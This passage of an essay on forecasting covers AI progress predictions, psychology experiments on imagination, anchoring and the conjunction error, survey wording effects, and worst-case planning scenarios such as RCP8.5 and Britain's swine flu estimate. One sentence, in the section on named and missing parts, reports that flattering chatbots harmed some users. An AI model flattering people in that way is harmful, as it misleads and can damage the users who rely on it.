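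After driverless cars worked, companies still had to expand city by city. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, a forecaster compares AI to a battery that charges faster than it discharges. He expected local regulation to keep driverless cars below 7% of American ride-hailing trips in 2027. The median expert on the institute's panel expects 20% by 2030.

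### Radiologists

In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, said that medical schools should stop training radiologists. He thought it was obvious that AI would read scans better than radiologists within five years, though he said it might take ten.

By 2025, American regulators had approved hundreds of AI tools for medical images. Yet training programs offered a record number of places in diagnostic radiology, and hospitals had trouble filling vacancies. Most tools looked for one kind of problem at a time, and some worked less well in hospitals that hadn't supplied the training data. Besides reading scans, radiologists choose examinations, consult other doctors and take legal responsibility for the diagnosis. The number of scans also kept growing.

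Hinton has since said that he spoke too broadly in 2016, that he meant only image analysis, and that he was wrong about the timing but not the direction. Even a correct forecast about image analysis wouldn't have justified his advice to stop training radiologists, which also depended on how hospitals would use the technology and how many scans they would order.

### Rodney Brooks's scorecard

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner, thought in 2018 that people were expecting far too much. On January 1 of that year he published predictions with target dates for self-driving cars, AI and space travel. He has graded them every New Year's Day since and plans to continue until 2050.

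Brooks was right that driverless cars would take much longer than their makers claimed. He also predicted that the next big idea in AI after deep learning would reach the public between 2023 and 2027, and he considers this prediction fulfilled by ChatGPT and similar systems, which became popular in 2023. But in January 2023, a few weeks after ChatGPT appeared, he wrote that he now expected overall progress to be even slower than he had thought five years earlier, which was a poor forecast for AI's capabilities.

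Many of Brooks's predictions give only the earliest year something could happen. Such a prediction fails only if the event happens before that year, so a skeptic will be right many times in a row if the field moves slowly. Closer calls, such as his prediction about driverless taxis, are more interesting. Brooks said that they would not pick people up and drop them off wherever they liked, even within a limited area, before 2032. Waymo was offering roughly that to anyone in San Francisco by 2024. Whether he was wrong depends on whether the cars count as driverless when remote staff help those that get stuck, and Brooks thinks the staff's involvement matters.

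### Capability and deployment

These cases seem to support the rule that people underestimate what AI will be able to do and overestimate how soon it will change anything. The Olympiad, the Riemann hypothesis and the time horizon fit the first half of the rule, while radiologists' jobs, AI propaganda and public concern about AI fit the second. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom Epoch AI quotes, similarly thinks models become impressive at the rate optimists predict but useful at the rate skeptics predict.

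Forecasters have sometimes overestimated AI's capabilities. They expected too much of driverless cars, and no company could have put millions of them on the road in 2020 even if every city had allowed it. The 2025 forecasts for SWE-bench Verified were also too high, by seven points in Epoch AI's survey and by more than ten in "AI 2027".

Forecasts of AI revenue have been both too low and too high. The 421 forecasters of 2025 expected about half of what AI companies earned. In 2024, however, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner sketched a scenario in which annualized AI revenue reached about $100 billion by 2026. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) puts OpenAI above $25 billion and Anthropic at about $20 billion in the spring of that year, and cites a more generous estimate of about $60 billion.

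The forecast for AI use at work may be another underestimate. The panel's median expert expected generative AI to assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030. Workers reported using it for 5.7% of their hours in August 2025, so reaching 18% would require growth of only about 25% a year. The share had grown by about 40% in the previous nine months, and at that rate it would reach 18% in early 2028. The institute had shown panelists a starting figure of 2%, about half of a later estimate for 2024, and this may have lowered their forecasts.

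Dividing the cases by type of task fits them better. Forecasters have tended to underestimate AI on computer-based tasks whose results are easy to check, such as mathematical proofs and much programming. They have tended to overestimate it where it must act in the physical world or where one mistake can kill somebody. This would explain why forecasts for cars erred in the opposite direction from those for mathematics, and why revenue, much of which comes from programmers, grew so fast. SWE-bench Verified is a small exception.

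The division was drawn from cases whose outcomes were already known, so it may not hold for new ones. Many of the predictions about cars also came from people selling them, while the forecasters in the tournament and on the panel had less to gain. The panel's forecast that driverless cars will provide 20% of ride-hailing trips by 2030 will be a fairer test, because the same people underestimated AI's progress in programming and mathematics.

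## Experiments on imagination, anchors and judged probability

Anyone who rode in a self-driving prototype in 2012 could easily picture streets full of driverless cars, and that may have made five years seem long enough to get there. Since the 1970s, psychologists have tested how people's expectations change after they picture an outcome, read a detailed story about it or see a number. Most of these experiments used students, and few concerned technology. Some of the effects are large and reliable, some have shrunk in bigger experiments, and several can move an estimate in either direction.

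### Picturing an outcome

Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, proposed that people often judge how common or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. This usually works, because common things are easier to recall. In one experiment, students had seven seconds to estimate how many words they could make from nine letters in two minutes. Across 16 such puzzles, the average estimate correlated at 0.96 with the average number of words students found.

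Judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind fails when they come easily for some other reason. Tversky and Kahneman asked 152 people whether each of five consonants, including K and R, appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place, but 105 people chose first place for most of them, probably because it is easier to think of words by their first letter. The choice of letters exaggerates the problem. Only eight consonants are more common in third place, and all five test letters were among them, so the same guess would have been right for most consonants.

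If people judge an event's likelihood by how easily they can imagine it, picturing it once might make it seem more likely, because it is easier to picture the second time. Carroll (1978) tested this in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*. Before the 1976 presidential election, 97 students were asked to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined a Carter victory gave him a better chance than those who imagined a Ford victory. Asking some students to explain the imagined result as well made no further difference. Carroll took this as a sign that the forecasts had changed because the result was easier to imagine, rather than because of the reasons students thought of.

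In Carroll's second experiment, 93 students imagined a champion college football team having a good or a bad season. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major bowl game, but they didn't predict a better win-loss record, even though teams earn those invitations by winning. Imagining an outcome may affect a yes-or-no impression more than a number that people have to work out, but a single null result is weak evidence for that.

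Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter (1982) found that people who imagined winning a contest or being arrested came to believe more strongly that it could happen to them. They then went door to door, telling some residents about the benefits of cable television and asking others to imagine enjoying the same benefits. Some weeks later, 47% of those who had imagined having cable subscribed, compared with 20% of the others. The percentages imply only about 40 households in each group, so the true difference could be anywhere from less than 10 points to nearly 50.

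In the cable study, residents who had pictured themselves watching cable were more interested in buying it than the others were, but they were not detectably more likely to predict that it would become popular. They had imagined only their own use of cable, so the result doesn't rule out an effect on people who read about a whole society changing.

Trying to imagine an event can also make it seem less likely if the event is hard to picture. In *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease*, Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues (1985) told students about an invented illness that was supposedly spreading on campus. Some students read about familiar symptoms, such as headaches and muscle aches, and others read about symptoms that are hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver. Students who imagined having the familiar symptoms thought they were more likely to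 catch the illness than students who only read about them. When the symptoms were hard to picture, students who tried to imagine the illness thought they were less likely to catch it than those who only read about it.

People rely less on how easily examples come to mind when they have a personal stake in the answer. Rothman and Schwarz (1998) asked young men to list either three or eight things they did that increased their risk of heart disease. Men with no family history of the disease rated their risk lower after listing eight things than after listing three, apparently because the difficulty of listing eight suggested that they weren't doing much wrong. Men with a family history seem to have judged by what they had written down, and they rated their risk higher after listing eight. Asking a forecaster for ten ways that AI could cause a disaster could therefore produce a higher or a lower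 estimate than asking for three.

### Picturing it again and again

People who work on AI forecasts may imagine the same future hundreds of times. Szpunar and Schacter (2013) tested the effect of such repetition on 30 students in *Get Real*. The students first listed people, places and objects they knew. A computer combined these at random, and for each combination the students imagined a pleasant, unpleasant or neutral encounter within the next five years. The next day they imagined half of the 90 events four times and the other half once, then rated each event's plausibility from 1 to 5.

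| Kind of event | Plausibility after one repetition that day | Plausibility after four |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 2.47 | 2.81 |
| Negative | 2.27 | 2.77 |
| Neutral | 2.66 | 2.79 |

The increases for positive and negative events were statistically significant, but the increase for neutral events wasn't. Plausibility rose most among students who also found the repeated events more arousing, easier to imagine and more detailed, though correlations from 30 people are imprecise. *Repetition-Related Reductions in Neural Activity during Emotional Simulations of Future Events*, a later experiment with 22 people, again found that people rated events as more plausible when they had imagined them more often (2.93 against 2.60).

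The emotional events started out less plausible than the neutral ones, and repetition closed the gap. Even after four repetitions, the average rating was below the middle of the scale. Szpunar and Schacter asked about plausibility instead of probability because they expected nearly all the probabilities to be close to zero. The experiment therefore supports the claim that repeatedly imagining a frightening or exciting future makes it feel less far-fetched, but it doesn't show that four repetitions would raise somebody's probability from 5% to 10%.

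A replication project gives another reason to expect modest effects. Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, retested 13 psychological effects on 6,344 people in 36 samples. In one of the original studies, British non-Muslims who spent a minute imagining a conversation with a Muslim stranger became more willing to meet Muslims. In the retest, this effect was significant and in the expected direction in only 4 of the 36 samples, and it was smaller than the original in all 36. The original study measured willingness, not probability, but its method and small groups resemble those of the older imagination experiments.

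### When picturing an outcome makes extremes seem less likely

Most futures that people picture aren't disasters. Kirshner (2024), in *Visual simulation and subjective probability estimation*, asked people to estimate where balls would land after falling through a machine that scatters them across a row of slots. Some of them first pictured a ball falling and landing. In one version, each of the outermost slots had a 12.2% chance of catching the ball. People who pictured a ball estimated 10.4% on average, and the others estimated 12.0%. For the middle of the row, the correct figure was 16.4%. People who pictured a ball estimated 18.4% on average, and the others estimated 17.1%. The people who pictured a ball were therefore too confident that it would land near the middle.

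When people pictured several balls landing in different places, the difference between the groups nearly disappeared. The supplement to *Visual Simulation and Subjective Probability Estimation* describes a similar experiment about everyday life, in which about 200 Americans estimated how long they would sleep on each of the next 100 nights. Those who first went over the previous night in detail expected to sleep less than four hours or more than ten on about 10 nights, while the others expected about 16 such nights. Oddly, the reported averages indicate that the second group had pictured more, so either somebody swapped the labels or the exercise didn't work as intended.

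These results are compatible with Carroll's. People judge whatever they picture to be more likely, so picturing a typical outcome leaves less probability for everything else. A forecaster who spends a week working out the most likely path for AI could end up giving too little probability to much faster and much slower progress. Someone who spends the week on a catastrophe could end up giving it too much.

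### Which memories raise an estimate

In *Imagining the Future*, Bordalo, Burro and colleagues (2025) offer a theory of when experience raises people's estimates of a new risk and when it lowers them. During 2020, they asked 4,525 Americans what percentage of people infected with COVID-19 would die. The median answer was 3.3% and the average was 8.6%, while a scientific estimate at the time was about 0.68%.

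Several things that had little to do with the virus influenced the answers. People who had been in the hospital for something else in the past year estimated other people's risk of dying at 11.8%, while the remaining respondents estimated it at 7.9%. The third of respondents who gave the highest estimates of how many Americans have red hair put the death rate at 12.2%, compared with 7.0% among the third who gave the lowest. Adults under 31 estimated their own risk at 8%, when it was about 0.01%, and people over 68 estimated theirs at 3.6%, when it was about 4.7%.

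In the theory, a person who thinks about a new risk recalls past experiences and uses them to imagine the event. Experiences that resemble the event come to mind more easily and are more useful for imagining it. But recalling one memory also makes it harder to recall another. In a simplified example of how these effects combine, someone draws on ten memories, three of which help them picture the event, so it seems 30% likely. Adding five more memories, three of which help, raises the share to 6 in 15, or 40%. Adding five that don't help lowers it to 3 in 15, or 20%.

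According to Bordalo and colleagues, a hospital stay resembles dying of COVID-19 enough to raise the estimate. Older people have survived many hardships that don't resemble it, and memories of those hardships make it harder to recall the experiences that do. Survey answers alone can't establish this, since people who have been in the hospital differ from others in many ways. Bordalo and colleagues also ran an experiment in which they prompted some people to recall particular kinds of experience before estimating the risk of a major cyberattack. Recalling experiences that seemed more similar to a cyberattack raised estimates more, even when the experiences had nothing to do with computers. It also weakened the influence of people's other experiences.

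AI has no close precedent, so the theory implies that forecasters will disagree partly because they have lived through different events, including ones that provide little evidence about AI. Someone who remembers the preparations for the year 2000 computer bug, which caused little damage, may find it hard to imagine a software disaster, while a person who was following epidemiologists in February 2020 may easily imagine experts being right about something that most people ignored.

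Thinking about disasters first can still be sensible. *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making* argues that people with limited time should consider the outcomes with the most at stake more often than their probability alone would justify. This helps them choose what to prepare for, but a person who then estimates the probability of such an outcome from how often it comes to mind will overestimate it.

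### Stories with more detail

A story becomes more convincing as its author adds causes and details, but it also becomes less probable. The chance that events A and B both happen can't exceed the chance that A happens. People who judge the combination more likely make what psychologists call the conjunction error.

In July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked 115 people at a forecasting conference in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts, to judge the probability of events in 1983. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would suspend relations. The average estimate was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion followed by a suspension. The analysts gave the less probable event an estimate more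 than three times as high because an invasion provided a reason for the suspension.

The second group may have learned something useful from the longer story. If the first group hadn't thought of Poland, its estimate was probably too low, and raising it would be a better correction than lowering the second group's. Similarly, someone who learns from a scenario that AI could speed up AI research has learned of a real mechanism. The error is to give the scenario a higher probability than the broader outcome it leads to.

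Rewording the question can also reduce the error. In another of Tversky and Kahneman's studies, people estimated what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. The second estimate was higher for 65% of people. When they were asked instead how many of 100 men fell into each group, only 25% made the mistake. The *Blackwell Handbook of Judgment and Decision Making* suggests that many of Kahneman and Tversky's problems were persuasive because readers could easily imagine them. Readers may therefore have been convinced partly by ease of imagination, the kind of influence the experiments were meant to expose.

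A scenario becomes less likely with each step it requires, even when every step is likely. If it has six steps, and each has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all six happening is 0.8⁶, or about 26%.

That calculation is easy to misuse. The 80% must be the chance of each step given that the earlier ones have occurred, but people often supply the chance of each step considered alone. Suppose AI progress is equally likely to be fast or slow, and each of the six steps has a 98% chance if it is fast and a 62% chance if it is slow. Considered alone, each step has an 80% chance, but the chance of all six is half of 0.98⁶ plus half of 0.62⁶, or about 47%, because fast progress makes all of them likely. The calculation also gives only the probability of that particular scenario. AI could come to do most office work in other ways, so a skeptic can't refute that forecast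 by listing ten things that one scenario requires.

### Named parts and missing parts

Dividing an outcome into named parts usually raises its total judged probability. Support theory, which Tversky and Koehler published in 1994, describes this with a quantity called support, the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for a description. If s is support, the judged probability of A rather than B is

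P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

When A consists of two separate possibilities, A1 and A2, the theory's main rule is

s(A) ≤ s(A1) + s(A2)

In probability theory, an event is exactly as likely as its parts combined, but people judge the two differently because naming the parts reminds them of reasons they had overlooked and draws attention to each part.

Tversky and Koehler asked students to estimate the share of American deaths due to various causes. Students who estimated "natural causes" as a single category gave it 58% on average. Those who estimated heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately gave answers that added up to 73%. Unnatural causes got 32% as a single category and 53% when split into accidents, homicide and other unnatural causes. Natural causes account for more than nine in ten deaths, so splitting the categories made the estimate for natural causes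 more accurate and the estimate for unnatural causes less accurate.

People's probabilities for mutually exclusive outcomes can add up to far more than 100%. When Fox and Tversky asked basketball fans for the chance that each of eight teams would win the championship, the typical fan's answers added up to about 240%. The fans' answers for the teams' two conferences added up to about 100%. Redelmeier and colleagues gave 52 physicians the same patient's history and asked each for the probability of one of four outcomes, from dying in the hospital to living more than ten years. Exactly one of the four had to happen, but the average answers totaled 164%.

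The rule applies to forecasts of delay as well as disaster. Asking separately about AI-enabled bioweapons, AI-enabled cyberattacks and loss of control of AI will probably produce a higher total than asking about AI catastrophes in general. Listing regulations, power shortages and reluctant managers should likewise raise the judged probability that AI spreads slowly. The same effect may help explain why respondents to the survey by Grace and colleagues gave late dates for full automation of labor, since they were asked about it right after questions about particular occupations.

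When people give named possibilities too much probability, they leave too little for unnamed ones. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein showed this in 1978 with fault trees, diagrams that engineers use to list the ways a system can fail. Their tree for a car that wouldn't start had branches for causes such as the battery, fuel and ignition, and a final branch for "all other problems". People who saw the full tree assigned about 8% of failures to the final branch. Others saw a tree with several major branches removed. Those causes now belonged under "all other problems", so its share should have risen to about 47%, but people gave it only 14%.

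Experienced mechanics noticed more, but they still gave the last branch of their shortened tree about 22% when it should have received about 44%. Some of this shortfall may reflect a reasonable inference, since people can assume that whoever drew a diagram of causes included the main ones. Readers of a report listing the main risks from AI may likewise trust it to be complete.

Vivid stories make people overestimate the dangers they describe, but these experiments weaken the common argument that such stories make people overestimate danger in general. People can still underestimate the total danger if the most likely cause of trouble is one that nobody has described. For example, the harm that flattering chatbots did to some users surprised most observers.

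Even the wording of a probability can bring unnamed cases to mind. In *Thinking About Low-Probability Events*, mock jurors read about a murder suspect who called a DNA match a coincidence. Jurors gave this defense more weight when the wording made it easy to imagine other people who would match. Some of the changes in wording had no bearing on the strength of the evidence. For example, a one-in-a-million chance of a match may sound like proof until a juror realizes that about five people in a city of five million would match.

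### Anchors

A number can influence an estimate even when no story comes with it. In 1974, Tversky and Kahneman described an experiment in which people watched a wheel of fortune that was marked from 0 to 100 but rigged to stop at 10 or 65. Each person then said whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than that number, and estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65. Paying people for accuracy didn't reduce the effect.

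Anchoring has replicated much better than imagined contact. Klein and colleagues told people that a quantity was either greater than a low number or less than a high one, then asked them to estimate it.

| Quantity | Average after a low anchor | Average after a high anchor | Actual value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height of Mount Everest | 11,800 feet (told "more than 2,000") | 34,500 feet (told "less than 45,500") | About 29,000 feet |
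| Population of Chicago | 1.03 million (told "more than 200,000") | 3.00 million (told "less than 5 million") | About 2.7 million |
| Babies born per day in the US | 3,200 (told "more than 100") | 26,700 (told "less than 50,000") | About 11,000 |
| San Francisco to New York | 2,850 miles (told "more than 1,500") | 3,990 miles (told "less than 6,000") | About 2,900 miles by road |

The effects were larger than in the original experiment. But the anchors in the table were true statements, and someone who knows nothing about Everest could reasonably take them as hints. Someone told that the mountain is more than 2,000 feet high, for example, would have little reason to guess 29,000. The replication is therefore strong evidence that people rely on numbers they have just considered, but weaker evidence that they do so when they know the numbers are irrelevant.

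Numbers that people happen to notice seem to have little or no effect on their estimates. In 2008, Critcher and Gilovich reported that an incidental number, such as one in a product's name, could shift an unrelated estimate. *Incidental Anchoring Bites the Dust* (2021) disputes this claim and cites new studies and a meta-analysis by David Shanks and colleagues, who reached the same conclusion. Two attempts to reproduce an effect from numbers flashed too briefly to notice also failed. Seeing 2027 printed on a concert ticket therefore probably won't influence someone's AI forecast, though a headline predicting superhuman AI in 2027 could well do so.

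Psychologists still don't know how anchoring works. One explanation is insufficient adjustment. People move away from an implausible anchor until they reach a value that seems plausible, so they stop at the end of the plausible range nearest the anchor. The other explanation is selective recall. Someone who considers whether Everest is 45,500 feet high thinks of snow, thin air and how few people reach the top, and those thoughts make a high estimate seem right.

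Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, consider the theory of selective recall already refuted because it failed other researchers' tests. They tested insufficient adjustment in four experiments with 898 people. If people adjust step by step from an anchor, those with less time should end up closer to it. In the first experiment, 180 people estimated the lengths of rivers after reading that each was shorter than a high number or longer than a low one. Estimates were on average 1,567 kilometers longer after high anchors than after low ones, but a time limit did not significantly increase this difference. They found no effect of time in the other three experiments either.

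The first test may not have put people under more time pressure. Those with a two-minute limit spent about half as long on the task as the others, but most of them answered only 12 to 17 of the 30 questions, so they may have had about as much time for each river. They also didn't report feeling more hurried. In other research, people who wrote down each step while negotiating a price did move gradually away from the starting number. Röseler and colleagues want to discard the current version of the theory but think some theory of adjustment will turn out to be right. Two of their four experiments used unusual response formats, a visual scale and a choice between two options, and anchoring was weak or absent in those. Changing how people answer may therefore reduce anchoring more than telling them to take their time.

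People can also anchor on the beginning of their own calculation. Tversky and Kahneman gave students five seconds to estimate a product. The median estimate was 512 for 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 × 6 × 7 × 8 and 2,250 for the same numbers in descending order. The correct answer is 40,320. Students apparently multiplied the first few numbers and guessed from there, which gives far too low a result when each step adds more than the last. Forecasters who judge an exponential trend by eye may make the same mistake. They can avoid it with a calculator, but they still have to judge how long the trend will last.

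### Wording in surveys about AI

Surveys of AI researchers are subject to similar effects. Grace and colleagues asked for the date of high-level machine intelligence in two ways. Some researchers gave a probability for each of several future years, and others named the years when the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The first group gave later dates, which moved the date for a 50% chance from 17 to 34 years away, even though the format shouldn't matter because both sets of answers describe points on the same curve.

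An individual researcher would be inconsistent in this way if they put the chance of machine intelligence within 20 years at 25%, but answered "in 20 years" when asked when the chance will reach 50%. Anchoring is one possible explanation, since the two questions contain different numbers. Another is that asking for the year when the chance reaches 90% seems to imply that it will eventually get that high, while asking for the chance by each of several years doesn't. Grace and colleagues combined both formats in their published date, which is reasonable when nobody knows which is better, but an average of two conflicting answers isn't necessarily closer to the truth.

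Sarma and colleagues estimate that changing the framing but not the definition shifts forecasts by 10 to 15 years. The combined forecast for machine intelligence moved by about as much between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. That move could still reflect a real change in respondents' views, because both surveys mixed the two formats. But comparing dates from surveys that framed the question differently can be misleading.

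Researchers' answers to questions about extinction show a pattern that looks like the conjunction error. Grace and colleagues asked some researchers for the probability that future advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The median answer was 5%. They asked others for the probability that this would happen because people couldn't control advanced AI systems. This is only one of the ways it could happen, but the median answer was 10%. The averages were closer together, at about 16% and 19%. The medians exaggerate the difference because so many people answer 5% or 10%.

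Asking for odds instead of percentages can have a much larger effect. The Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public about the risk of human extinction by 2100. People who answered in percentages typically gave a few percent. Others saw examples of rare events, such as the odds of dying from a lightning strike, and answered in the form "1 in X". Their median estimate was less than one in a million, more than ten thousand times lower.

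Asking for percentages probably inflates estimates of small risks. Many people think of 1% as the smallest answer they can give, so someone who means "almost certainly not" may write 1% or 2%. But the examples in the other version are also very low anchors. The experiment changed the examples and the format together, so it can't show which mattered more, though it shows that many respondents had no stable number in mind. Readers can learn little from a headline reporting that the public sees a 5% chance of extinction unless they know how the question was asked.

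### From students to practiced forecasters

Professionals make many of the same errors, as the Istanbul analysts, the physicians and the mechanics did when answering questions in or near their own fields. In a 1987 study by Northcraft and Neale, real estate agents visited a house and received an information packet on it. Agents whose packet gave an asking price of $149,900 valued the house about $14,500 higher than agents whose packet said $119,900, and most of them said they hadn't relied on the asking price. In another study, German legal professionals read about a shoplifter and rolled loaded dice. Those who rolled a total of 9 gave sentences of about eight months on average, compared with about five months for those who rolled a 3. Only a few dozen people took part, so the exact difference is uncertain.

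But these professionals were giving quick, unscored answers to a researcher's question. Practiced forecasters can look up base rates, write down their reasons and revise their numbers for weeks. Some of them also avoid an error that matters for forecasts of pace: giving nearly the same probability for a short period as for a long one. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and Gardner describe a test in which forecasters estimated the chance that the Syrian government would fall. One group of ordinary forecasters gave a 40% chance for the next three months, and a separate group gave 41% for six months. Superforecasters gave 15% and 24%. At a constant risk, a 15% chance in three months implies about 28% in six, so the superforecasters were nearly consistent.

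Forecasters developed that skill on questions that settled within about a year, so they could find out when they were wrong. People who forecast AI's effects over decades get no such feedback. They also spend much longer with their scenarios than any student spent imagining a Carter victory, and no experiment has measured how spending months with a scenario changes the probability a person gives it. Experiments in which forecasters read best and worst cases are closer to their situation, as are studies of training against bias, but those also last hours or days.

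Consistent forecasts can be inaccurate, because a forecaster can avoid every error in these experiments and still start from the wrong reference class. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters did worse on the questions about AI progress than experts with less forecasting practice.

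## How worst-case scenarios have affected forecasts and plans

Companies and governments often write best-case and worst-case scenarios to stop planners from being too sure of a single future. In experiments, reading such scenarios has sometimes widened the range of people's forecasts, as intended, and sometimes made their forecasts less accurate. Outside the laboratory, people often make the more basic mistake of treating a scenario written for planning as a forecast.

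### Experiments with written scenarios

In *When providing best-case and worst-case scenarios can be detrimental*, Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal (2019) asked 68 business students to forecast the next week's demand for six phones and tablets from charts of past weekly demand. Demand varied randomly around 125 units, so the best forecast was always 125. Some students saw only the charts. Others also read an optimistic and a pessimistic scenario for each product, with details such as good economic conditions or a dispute with a supplier.

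Students without scenarios missed by 16.9 units on average. Those who read mild scenarios missed by 24.3, and those who read strongly worded ones missed by 23.4. A standard forecasting program missed by 10.7. The students seem to have used whichever scenario fitted the latest data. If demand had just risen, they used the optimistic scenario as a reason to expect further rises and discounted the pessimistic one. For each unit by which the last week's demand exceeded the average, students without scenarios raised their forecasts by about 1.1 units, and students with scenarios by about 1.5. They should have ignored the latest week, because the variation was random.

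The scenarios didn't reduce overconfidence either. The standard deviation of demand was 12.5 units for some products and 25 for others, but the students' answers implied a standard deviation of about 5 or 6 for both groups of products, with or without scenarios. The students still rated the scenarios as useful.

Giving people a balanced pair of scenarios can also distort how they see each one. In *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting* (2019), the same researchers and two colleagues asked people to forecast product demand or a stock index, assuming a particular scenario came true. People made more extreme forecasts if they had also read the opposite scenario, although it was irrelevant to the question.

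Other experiments found that scenarios widen the range of outcomes people consider, as planners want. Schoemaker (1993), in *Multiple Scenario Development*, had MBA students give ranges for quantities such as a company's profit margin or market share. Their ranges became wider after they worked with scenarios. That is usually an improvement, since people's ranges tend to be much too narrow. According to *Unpacking the Future*, ranges that should contain the outcome 90% of the time typically contain it only 50 to 60% of the time. Schoemaker suggests that people overestimate the likelihood of detailed stories, and that this bias offsets their tendency to ignore outcomes they haven't thought about. But his study had no control group, so some of the widening may have had other causes.

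In *Confidence and uncertainty in judgmental forecasting*, Kuhn and Sniezek (1996) had 186 participants read one scenario, two or none (the control group), then forecast quantities such as Chicago's murder rate over the next fifty years. Reading any scenario made people more confident, and two conflicting scenarios raised confidence as much as one did. The number and type of scenarios also affected how uncertain the forecasts were, which Kuhn and Sniezek measured separately from confidence. A person who reads two conflicting scenarios can therefore feel more confident without having a better idea of how wrong the forecast could be.

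The participants in all these studies were students. *Effect of scenario planning on field experts' judgment of long-range investment decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) studied transport executives and officials who were advising American agencies on which roads, railways and port facilities to build. Before and after a day of working with several scenarios, the experts said whether the agency should make each investment and how sure they were. At one agency, a port, 69% of their judgments changed, but their average confidence stayed at 81%. After studying a single scenario, experts tended to favor investments that had proved useful in it and to turn against those that hadn't. They also came to prefer more flexible investments, which is sensible under uncertainty even if their forecasts haven't improved.

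Scenarios seem most likely to bias a central estimate when a forecaster has to give one number and recent news fits one of the scenarios. After a month of impressive AI releases, someone who has read one fast and one slow scenario may just believe the fast one. Scenarios are more likely to correct overconfidence when the forecaster gives a range, the range was too narrow, and the scenarios cover both ends of it. Extending only one end also shifts the median. If someone thinks a milestone is equally likely to arrive at any time between 2030 and 2040, then reads a fast scenario and moves the start of the range to 2027, the median moves from 2035 to the middle of 2033. That is an improvement only if the scenario gave them a good reason to think 2027 was possible.

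### RCP8.5 and "business as usual"

Climate scientists can't simulate every possible future, so they run their models on a few shared scenarios of greenhouse gas emissions. RCP8.5, published in 2011, was the highest of four. In it, annual carbon dioxide emissions triple by 2100 and coal use rises fivefold. *On the death of RCP8.5* (Hausfather, Peters and Forster, 2026) puts it at about the 90th percentile of the scenarios then available for a world without climate policy, so it was an unlikely outcome even if governments did nothing.

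Many people nevertheless described RCP8.5 as "business as usual", meaning what would happen without new policies. Hausfather and colleagues partly blame poor communication between the energy modelers who write scenarios and the climate scientists who use them. Scientists also had a good reason to run the scenario, because the effects of a large change are easier to distinguish from natural variation. But when studies of crops, floods or disease estimated the damage under RCP8.5, readers mistook the results for predictions.

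In 2020, Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters argued in *Nature* that researchers should stop presenting RCP8.5, the worst-case emissions scenario, as the most likely outcome. They said it had become less plausible every year as clean energy got cheaper and coal use leveled off. Schwalm, Glendon and Duffy defended the scenario the same year in *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions*. They found that total CO2 emissions since 2005 were within 1% of the RCP8.5 figure, and calculated that the scenario was also the best match for emissions up to mid-century under current and stated policies.

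Close agreement over 15 years is weak evidence about 2100, for the same reason that early adoption data are weak evidence about where adoption will level off. Critics also pointed out that some of the newer, more moderate scenarios matched near-term emissions better. The defenders' claim about mid-century was more important, because many people who use climate scenarios, such as engineers and insurers, don't need to look much further ahead. Schwalm and colleagues maintained in a further reply that RCP8.5 was neither problematic nor misleading.

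*High radiative forcing climate scenario relevance analyzed with a ten-million-member ensemble* later compared SSP5-8.5, the successor to RCP8.5, with a large set of probabilistic projections. It estimated that the chance of emissions in 2100 exceeding those in SSP5-8.5 was well below 1%. That figure depends on the projections' assumptions about growth and technology, so it is better evidence that the scenario is very unlikely than of its exact probability.

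The newest set of climate scenarios drops the old high-emissions scenario. Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7*, judge its emissions implausible because of cheaper renewable energy, climate policies and recent emission trends. They designed a new "High" scenario with the highest emissions they still consider plausible. They don't assign probabilities to the scenarios because researchers disagree on the judgments this would require, but they expect the highest and lowest scenarios to be less likely than those in between.

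Hausfather (2026), in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, ran the old and new scenarios through the same simple climate model.

| Scenario | Carbon dioxide emitted 2024–2100 (billion tons) | Warming by 2100, central estimate |
|---|---|---|
| SSP5-8.5, the old worst case | About 7,600 | 4.7°C |
| High: governments roll back current policies | 3,820 | 3.3°C |
| Medium: policies of 2025 continue | 2,814 | 2.9°C |

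People misread the change in opposite ways. President Trump posted that a UN climate committee had admitted its projections were wrong, although the old worst-case scenario's developers had never meant it as a projection of what was likely. Others treated the whole difference in warming between that scenario and current policies as progress. Hausfather attributes only about 0.7°C of it to changes in policy and technology. The remaining degree or so reflects how unlikely the old scenario was to begin with. Hausfather has criticized the misuse of RCP8.5 for years, so he isn't neutral. But he gets the 0.7°C by comparing current policies with the average of the older no-policy scenarios, which is a much fairer starting point than the highest of them.

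Retiring the scenario doesn't rule out severe warming. The climate may respond to emissions more strongly than expected, and in Hausfather's calculations the 90% range for the High scenario extends to 4.4°C. Planners who drop an unlikely emissions path still have to consider the other ways a bad outcome could happen.

### The 65,000 deaths that Britain planned for

British officials plan for emergencies with a "reasonable worst case", a severe scenario that excludes the most far-fetched possibilities. On July 16, 2009, a month after swine flu first killed someone in Britain, England's Chief Medical Officer, Liam Donaldson, cited a reasonable worst case of 65,000 deaths. The figure was based on 30% of the population falling ill and 0.35% of those people dying. The low end of the same planning range was about 3,000 deaths.

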